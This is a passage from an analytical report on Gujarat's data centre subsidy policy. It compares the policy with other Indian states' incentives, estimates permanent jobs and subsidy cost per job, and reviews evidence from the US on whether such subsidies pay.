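Companies have long promised very large investments in Gujarat. Since 2003 the state has held an investment summit called Vibrant Gujarat, usually every two years, where companies sign memorandums with it. At the 2011 summit they promised about Rs 20.8 lakh crore, not far below the current total for data centres. The state's socio-economic review for 2011-12 recorded only about Rs 29,800 crore of actual investment, or 1.4 per cent of the amount promised.

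That review was published too early to be a fair final count, since large factories take several years to build. Summit totals also include thousands of memorandums from all kinds of companies, while the data centre list has 27 proposals, several of them from India's richest groups. The 2011 figure is best taken as a reason not to treat a pledge as money that a company has decided to spend.

Gujarat would reach 7.5 GW if developers built just under a third of the capacity they have proposed, so it could still meet the target if many applicants dropped out. That margin shrinks once the High-Powered Committee chooses which projects to approve. If the committee approves exactly 7.5 GW and half of that is never built, the rejected applicants may already have taken their money and customers to another state.

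### The government's record on semiconductors

The government mainly answers doubts about delivery by pointing to Gujarat's semiconductor industry. In his launch speech, Sanghavi first recalled two failures, a national semiconductor plan from 1976 that had collapsed by 1990 and a later plan for a chip park in Hyderabad whose land became real estate in 2009. He said Gujarat had broken this pattern, with more than three semiconductor plants opening in the state within four months.

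These openings are evidence that Gujarat can find land, connect utilities and help a complicated factory get its permits. Reliance and the other applicants will need the same help. But the plants he cited are OSAT facilities, which package and test chips made elsewhere. They are much easier to build than a chip fabrication plant and use far less electricity than a hyperscale data centre.

The chip plants also received much more generous help with construction. The central government agreed to pay half the cost of the American company Micron's US$2.75 billion plant at Sanand, near Ahmedabad, and Gujarat agreed to pay another fifth. The plant costs about as much as L&T Vyoma's 250 MW campus. Under the data centre policy, the estimated construction subsidies for a 1 GW campus cover less than 6 per cent of its cost, so a developer has to be far more confident of finding customers than Micron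 had to be.

Tata's chip factory at Dholera, still under construction in early December, is a closer match in cost and in its need for reliable power and water.

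## How other states compete, and whether subsidies pay

Gujarat's offer closely resembles one that Maharashtra made a month earlier. For a 1 GW campus, Gujarat's offer is worth nearly twice as much as the package Andhra Pradesh gave Google. Studies of American data centres find that they add some local jobs, but few for the money invested. A recent audit in the US state of Georgia estimated that companies would have built 70 per cent of its data centres without the state's tax break.

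### Whether Gujarat was first

The launch publicity called the policy the first of its kind in India. Modhwadia went further in September, telling the Assembly it was "the only such policy in India" that suited users, producers and the environment, Prokerala reported.

Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu adopted data centre policies in 2021. The *UP Data Center Policy 2021* sets a target of 900 MW. According to ThePrint, Haryana followed in 2022 and exempted data centres from electricity duty for 20 years, the same period as Gujarat's refund.

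Maharashtra moved to subsidise green hyperscale sites before Gujarat did, approving a scheme in October 2024 for parks of at least 500 MW running entirely on green energy. The Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Cabinet Approves Green Integrated Data Centre Parks* described that scheme, too, as a first for India. Gujarat may be the first to subsidise desalination plants for data centres, since the published terms of the other states compared here do not include them.

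### What six states offer

| State | Target | Minimum size | Help with power | Capital aid | Green requirement | Leading project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | 7.5 GW | 150 MW | Re 1 per unit for 20 years | 2.5% at Dholera; all aid up to 75% | 51% | Reliance and Meta, 168 MW |
| Maharashtra | 30 to 40 GW by 2047 | 500 MW per park | Re 1 per unit for 10 or 20 years | Up to 75% for the largest parks | 51% | Lodha, 2 GW planned |
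| Andhra Pradesh (Google's terms) | 6.5 GW | None reported | Re 1 per unit for up to 15 years, capped | 10% of plant and machinery | None reported | Google, over 1 GW |
| Uttar Pradesh | 2 GW more | 40 MW per park | 50 to 100% off transmission charges for 25 years | Interest subsidy of up to Rs 50 crore per park | 50% by 2030, as an aim | Hiranandani, 250 MW |
| Tamil Nadu (2021 policy) | None reported | None reported | Electricity tax subsidy for 5 years | Up to 50% of land cost, for up to 10 acres | 30% for some incentives | AdaniConneX, Chennai |
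| Haryana | None reported | 10 MW for the top category | Operating aid of up to Rs 8 crore a year | 20%, up to Rs 25 crore | None reported | None reported |

Tamil Nadu's terms may be out of date. Shetty and Chandra described them in the past tense in August 2026.

Haryana caps its 20 per cent capital aid at Rs 25 crore, according to The Tribune's *Haryana cabinet clears 10 new industrial policies*. That is about 3 per cent of the cost of a 10 MW data centre and 0.03 per cent of the cost of a 1 GW campus.

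Uttar Pradesh notified its new policy on 9 July 2026, the day Gujarat launched its own. According to the Government of Uttar Pradesh's *UP Data Centre Policy 2026* (2026), the policy's main attraction for a large campus is cheaper transmission. Every 10 paise cut from the per-unit charge would save the 1 GW campus about Rs 91 crore a year. The state limits this benefit to the first eight parks or 2 GW, and offers a special package to projects above 500 MW.

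Uttar Pradesh is also stricter than Gujarat appears to be about making companies finish their projects. A company has three years from approval to open, or five if it commits to 200 MW. To get the stamp duty exemption, it must provide a bank guarantee, which the state releases only when the data centre starts operating. The state has reason to be careful. By June 2025, four years after the state's first policy, companies had proposed 644 MW but opened only 133 MW, according to a summary by the Government of Uttar Pradesh.

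### Maharashtra's June amendment

Maharashtra's original green scheme covered only three parks, all in the Mumbai region. Each park needed Rs 30,000 crore of investment over ten years and received no incentives until it had spent Rs 10,000 crore, according to Telecom Review Asia's *Maharashtra approves green data centre parks to boost digital infrastructure*.

The state loosened the scheme on 9 June 2026. Power Peak Digest's *Maharashtra expands green data center park policy statewide* (2026) lists the main changes:

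- The state will support 20 parks instead of three, anywhere in Maharashtra.
- The green requirement for core operations fell from 100 to 51 per cent.
- Parks with Rs 30,000 crore of investment get Re 1 per unit for 10 years, and those with Rs 60,000 crore or more get it for 20 years.
- Parks in the Rs 60,000 crore group can also get an "Industrial Promotion Subsidy" equal to 75 per cent of eligible investment.
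- Developers get a 4 per cent interest subsidy for up to 10 years, capped at Rs 25 crore a year.
- The state counts investment by a park's owner, developer and occupants together.

A month later, Gujarat offered the same green share, power subsidy and interest subsidy, and also used the 75 per cent figure and joint counting. Both schemes include a figure of Rs 60,000 crore, but in Gujarat it caps the investment that can count towards the subsidies. Gujarat almost certainly had Maharashtra's terms in mind when it drafted its own, unless the same developers had asked both governments for them.

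Gujarat's 75 per cent is a ceiling on all aid combined. Maharashtra's is probably a ceiling too, because the state has generally used Industrial Promotion Subsidies to refund state tax that companies have paid. The two figures may still not be equivalent. If Maharashtra paid its subsidy in full on Rs 60,000 crore of eligible investment, one park would receive Rs 45,000 crore.

Gujarat offers smaller hyperscale projects better terms than Maharashtra does. A 500 MW campus costing Rs 40,000 crore would receive about Rs 9,100 crore in power subsidy over 20 years in Gujarat, compared with about Rs 4,600 crore over 10 years in Maharashtra. A 150 MW campus on its own would be too small for Maharashtra's park scheme.

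Gujarat and Maharashtra offer identical power subsidies for a 1 GW campus, so Gujarat's subsidy removes a disadvantage but does not give the state a clear lead. A developer would choose mainly on other grounds. Maharashtra has Mumbai's undersea cables and existing market, while Gujarat still needs customers, skilled workers and supporting industries, according to Outlook India.

Maharashtra also gave the new terms to projects it had already approved. Their developers had accepted the 100 per cent green requirement, so the state may be paying more for parks they would have built anyway. Alternatively, some of those parks may have been unlikely to go ahead without better terms.

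Such announcements are hard to compare. The property developer Lodha and other companies plan one of the scheme's best-known projects, a 2 GW park, for Rs 30,000 crore, according to Realty & More's *Maharashtra Govt and Lodha Developers sign Rs 30K crore MoU*. That is Rs 15 crore per megawatt, about a fifth of the usual construction cost, so the Rs 30,000 crore can pay for only part of the park.

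### Google in Andhra Pradesh

Google announced its largest investment in India in October 2025, a data centre hub of at least 1 GW around Visakhapatnam. Andhra Pradesh's order covered Rs 87,520 crore of investment and capped the incentives at Rs 22,002 crore, according to The Week's *Google's Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025). The main terms were:

- a 25 per cent discount on 480 acres of land
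- a capital subsidy of 10 per cent on plant and machinery, over 10 years
- a full refund of net SGST on construction, up to Rs 2,245 crore
- Re 1 off each unit of electricity, up to Rs 4,800 crore in total

The electricity discount runs for 10 years, with five more if Google reaches the promised investment and capacity. Google also gets cheaper water and pays no electricity duty, according to The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google's Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar* (2025).

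Andhra Pradesh's subsidy cap is a quarter of the planned investment. Gujarat's subsidies for a 1 GW campus would total about Rs 40,000 crore over 20 years. Most of the difference is in the power subsidy. A campus using 9.1 billion units of electricity a year would reach Andhra Pradesh's Rs 4,800 crore limit on that subsidy in just over five years, while Gujarat would pay Rs 18,200 crore over 20 years.

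Subsidies were only part of the attraction. An Andhra Pradesh official told The News Minute that plentiful water was the main reason data centres were coming to Visakhapatnam. The state also set aside up to 15 acres for a cable landing station, which Gujarat does not yet have, and gave the project a licence to distribute its own electricity.

Some of Andhra Pradesh's costs fall outside the cap. *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India's Data Centres* (Rajshekhar, 2026) reports that the state must also pay for a canal to bring river water to the city, and must then supply each site. Rajshekhar, a journalist, expects the public to pay for this and for new power lines.

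The project has moved further than anything at Dholera, but it faces opposition. After the foundation stone ceremony, the retired energy secretary E.A.S. Sarma asked the central government to revoke environmental clearances for data centres in the state, according to The Free Press Journal's *How can Andhra provide millions of gallons a day when local reservoirs*. The state's High Court is also hearing a challenge to the use of temple land for one of Google's three sites.

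Reliance has a similar deal in Andhra Pradesh. Rajshekhar reports that the state offered it Rs 19,000 crore in incentives for a 1 GW campus, including up to Rs 3,114 crore off its power bills. Reliance, which is behind Gujarat's most definite project, therefore has another large site to expand if it becomes dissatisfied with Gujarat.

### The case for subsidies

Modhwadia argued mainly that India stores too little of the data it generates, and that the data centre industry would create high-tech jobs and bring skilled Indians home from abroad. As an example, he said many senior executives at Gujarat's new semiconductor plants had returned from other countries. Chip plants employ many more engineers than data centres do, so data centres would probably bring fewer people back.

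Data centres could also help renewable power companies find buyers. An executive in the battery business told Rajshekhar that India's distribution companies had not been signing contracts for new power, while data centres were "bankable customers". This is a good argument in Gujarat, where new solar farms struggle to sell their midday output. But the owners of coal and gas plants with spare capacity want the same customers, and the policy lets them supply up to 49 per cent of a campus's electricity.

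Control over data is a better argument for building in India than in Gujarat specifically. The head of a Bengaluru data centre company told Rajshekhar that foreign sites serve 90 per cent of the data Indians use. He also recalled that Microsoft had cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company with Russian shareholders. A data centre in India would not have prevented that, because Microsoft controls its software wherever the servers are. American law can also require US companies to hand over data they hold abroad. An Indian-owned cloud service would offer more protection, and it could operate from any state.

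Large investments sometimes make neighbouring businesses more productive. *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill 2026), a draft review by a student intern at an American think tank, cites a well-known study of US counties that competed for large factories. Five years after a factory opened, existing plants in the winning counties were about 12 per cent more productive than those in the runner-up counties. The gains were largest where the new factory used similar workers and technology. A data centre employs few people, so its neighbours would probably gain less.

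The most practical argument for Gujarat's subsidies is that rival states already offer them. If Maharashtra offers a subsidy of Re 1 per unit of electricity and Gujarat offers none, a 1 GW campus in Gujarat starts with a disadvantage of Rs 911 crore a year. Cheaper land cannot make up for that, since the land for a whole campus might cost only Rs 500 crore.

### How many permanent jobs

Gujarat does not appear to have published a jobs estimate for the policy. Modhwadia gave the Assembly no figure when he spoke about direct and indirect employment.

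Projects elsewhere give a rough idea of how many jobs data centres create. Maharashtra expected about 500 direct jobs from the Rs 1.6 lakh crore it hoped to attract in 2024, according to The Free Press Journal. Hill gives 357 permanent jobs for the OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas. *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) reports over 300 operations jobs at a Meta site in Nebraska that cost more than US$2.5 billion. The Human Rights Forum, an Indian campaign group, cites company documents that give a permanent workforce of 1,725 for Google's three sites around Visakhapatnam (The News Minute, *Google Adani data centre Chinmayi's Simhachalam post sparks debate with TDP*, 2026).

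The table applies these figures to a 1 GW campus in Gujarat that costs Rs 80,000 crore and receives Rs 40,000 crore in subsidies.

| Basis | Permanent jobs | Subsidy per job (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra's forecast, scaled by investment | 250 | 160 |
| Abilene, scaled by capacity | 300 | 130 |
| Meta in Nebraska, scaled by investment | 1,000 | 40 |
| Google in Visakhapatnam, counted as 1 GW | 1,725 | 23 |

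Even the lowest figure, Rs 23 crore, is about US$2.4 million per job, or Rs 1.2 crore for each year the job lasts. It may be too low. Rajshekhar puts the three Google sites at 2.5 GW in total, which would mean 690 jobs per gigawatt and a subsidy of Rs 58 crore per job. But about half of Gujarat's subsidy is refunded tax, so the cost would fall by about half if the campus would not have come without the subsidy.

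These estimates imply that building the full 7.5 GW would create about 1,900 to 13,000 permanent jobs in a state of about 70 million people.

Construction and suppliers would add more jobs. The Nebraska site employed over 1,300 construction workers at its peak, and Maharashtra expected six indirect jobs for each direct one. A party allied with Andhra Pradesh's government claimed the Google project would create 1.88 lakh (188,000) direct and indirect jobs, according to Accuracy Shipping's *Google Data Centre in Visakhapatnam will create 1.88 lakh jobs*. That would require more than 100 other jobs for every permanent one at the sites, which is very hard to believe.

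### What happens to local employment

Counting a data centre's staff misses the jobs it creates or displaces nearby. Comparing places with and without data centres is also misleading, because companies tend to choose areas that are already growing.

In *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026), the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared American counties that got a data centre with counties where a company announced one and then cancelled it. They used about 1,500 data centres and 52 cancelled projects. Over the first decade, employment in data processing rose by 56 per cent in places that got their first large data centre. The industry is small in most counties, so this and the growth in telecommunications added only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and house prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent.

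The comparison includes few cancelled projects, and companies may have cancelled some because the local economy or power supply was getting worse. That would make the effect of the completed data centres look too large. Bahar and Wright have also revised their published estimates as they added more sites.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. It focused on old transport corridors, where companies could lay long-distance fibre cheaply, and on places with access to those cables, because these features made some counties more attractive to data centres for reasons unrelated to their recent growth. It found that data centres increased total employment, the number of businesses and wages. It also found higher house prices and water use and, later, higher electricity prices.

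A third American study found that county employment rose by about 3.5 per cent after a data centre opened, according to Straight Arrow News' *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* (2026). The study described the gains as small for the size of the investment, and found that cities received more of them than rural areas did. Dholera is still mostly empty, so many of the suppliers and better-paid workers would probably be in Ahmedabad, 100 km away.

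Local governments in the United States can also collect a lot of property tax from data centres. Hill reports that data centres provide about 38 per cent of general revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them. Indian local governments raise far less from property tax, so Gujarat cannot count on a similar benefit.

### Would the companies have come anyway?

A subsidy brings no additional investment if the company would have built the same campus without it. Researchers cannot observe what the company would have done, so they estimate it, and their estimates vary widely.

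The US state of Georgia has exempted data centres from sales tax since 2018. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) reports a University of Georgia estimate that 70 per cent of the state's data centres would exist without the exemption. The exemption cost Georgia US$474 million in the 2025 financial year. The other 30 per cent of data centres accounted for 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operations jobs, and added about US$1.26 billion to the state's economy. They brought in US$41.5 million in state tax, or about 9 cents for each dollar given up. The audit put the fiscal return lower, at 4 per cent.

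The state's previous evaluation, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Sales Tax Exemption Summary* (2023), found almost the opposite, reporting that 90 per cent of the large data centres would not have been in Georgia without the exemption. Such a big change in three years suggests that neither figure is very reliable.

Broader research on business subsidies supports the later estimate. A 2018 study by the Upjohn Institute, an American employment research centre, found that 75 to 98 per cent of subsidised companies would have made the same choice without the money, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026).

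It is possible to work out what different estimates would mean for Gujarat. A 1 GW campus costs the state about Rs 40,000 crore if it would have come anyway, but only about Rs 20,000 crore if it comes because of the policy, since the refunded taxes then cost the state nothing. If *p* is the share of campuses that come because of the policy, the state's cost for each additional campus, in crore of rupees, is:

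cost = 40,000 ÷ *p* − 20,000

| Share that comes because of the policy | Cost per additional 1 GW campus (Rs crore) |
|---|---|
| 90% (Georgia's earlier estimate) | 24,000 |
| 50% | 60,000 |
| 30% (Georgia's later estimate) | 113,000 |
| 12% (middle of the general research, according to Hill) | 313,000 |

At 30 per cent, Gujarat would spend more on each additional campus than the Rs 80,000 crore it costs to build one. It would spend less only if the share were above 40 per cent. The formula leaves out the taxes Gujarat would keep and any wider benefits, but those would have to be very large to justify the spending at the lower shares.

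The American estimates may be too low for Gujarat because its subsidies are much larger. Bahar and Wright found that incentives were worth only about 2 per cent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centres, and concluded that power, land and fibre decided where companies built. Gujarat's subsidies would be worth 21 per cent of construction costs, even after a discount for delayed payment. An investor is much more likely to change location for 21 per cent than for 2 per cent, particularly when choosing between similar Indian states.

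Gujarat's own record is mixed evidence on whether larger subsidies are needed. Its small earlier subsidies had attracted no commercial data centres by early 2025, but Reliance and L&T Vyoma were already planning a combined 1.25 GW before the new policy. If both projects would have gone ahead on the old terms, subsidising them under the new policy would use up a sixth of its 7.5 GW limit without adding any investment.

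### American states reconsider

This year 28 of the 38 American states with data centre tax breaks considered bills to reduce or end them, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026).

The main concern is that costs have grown much faster than governments expected. Georgia raised its cost forecast for the 2026 financial year by 664 per cent, to US$2.5 billion, according to a report by the watchdog Good Jobs First, summarised in AutoInformed's *Data Center Tax Abatements Threaten State Budgets and You*. Ohio's losses rose from US$555 million in 2024 to US$1.6 billion in 2025, and its governor stopped accepting new applicants. Fourteen US states do not publish full figures for their losses.

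Gujarat is better protected against such surprises. The American exemptions usually cover servers, so their cost rises whenever companies buy more expensive AI chips. Gujarat excludes chips from eligible investment and limits the subsidised capacity, although it may still refund the SGST on chips.

### States bidding against one another

Andhra Pradesh's deal with Google set off a public argument with neighbouring Karnataka. Priyank Kharge, Karnataka's technology minister, called the incentives an "economic disaster", according to Deccan Herald's *Andhra Pradesh's Google incentive package is economic disaster*. He was responding to opposition parties' criticism of his government for losing the project. A minister can therefore expect criticism for losing a data centre as well as for overpaying for one, and the cost of overpaying shows up only gradually in later budgets.

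An Andhra Pradesh official told The News Minute that the incentives were standard. Karnataka officials disagreed and said their own policy offered no SGST waiver. They also questioned whether Andhra Pradesh could afford the package, since it had the largest revenue deficit of any Indian state in 2022-23.

States have continued to compete, mostly by offering cheaper electricity. Rajshekhar reports that Odisha offers 30 per cent off power bills for five years and that Telangana promises power at the cost of generation. If every state offers a similar discount, companies have no reason to change their plans, but each state pays more. Hill cites research estimating that competition between American states transferred about US$40 billion to companies and produced about US$13 billion in gains.

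Opposition to the subsidies has been much louder in Andhra Pradesh than in Gujarat. Andhra Pradesh's main opposition party says the Google project will use the city's resources without creating jobs or revenue, according to NewsDrum's *YSRCP slams Andhra CM for hiding Adani deal behind Google data centre*. The state's ruling party replies that its 6.5 GW plan is restrained, because companies want to build more than 10 GW. Gujarat's opposition parties do not appear to have run a similar campaign against the policy, although a question in the Assembly prompted Modhwadia's September statement.

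Rajshekhar, an independent critic, argues that India as a whole is subsidising an industry that will create few jobs, pay little tax and do little to advance the country's own AI. Some people in the industry also doubt the announced capacity. An executive at an AI company told him that a firm might announce 100 MW, build 10 MW, and add more only when customers had filled the first 10 MW.

### A national framework

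Consultants at EY propose a common national baseline for data centres that would leave states free to add their own incentives. It would set deadlines for permits, require operators to report their energy and water use, and establish minimum standards for reliability and security. Common rules would help companies that operate in several states, and the reporting would make Gujarat's green requirement easier to check. States could still outbid one another, because EY does not propose a limit on subsidies.

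The central government's draft policy of September 2025 offered developers a tax exemption of up to 20 years if they met targets for capacity, energy efficiency and employment, according to Aryan's *Govt proposes tax exemption of up to 20 years for data centre*. Gujarat's published terms include no comparable targets for efficiency or jobs. The electronics ministry has since reopened consultations, and Shetty and Chandra wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet issued a final policy.

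A national cap on state aid per megawatt would directly limit the bidding between states. The European Union already restricts the aid its member governments can give to individual companies. In India, a cap would most hurt the states with the weakest cable links and fewest existing customers, because subsidies are one of the few advantages they can create quickly. Gujarat would probably be among them, while Maharashtra could still rely on Mumbai's cable links and customers.
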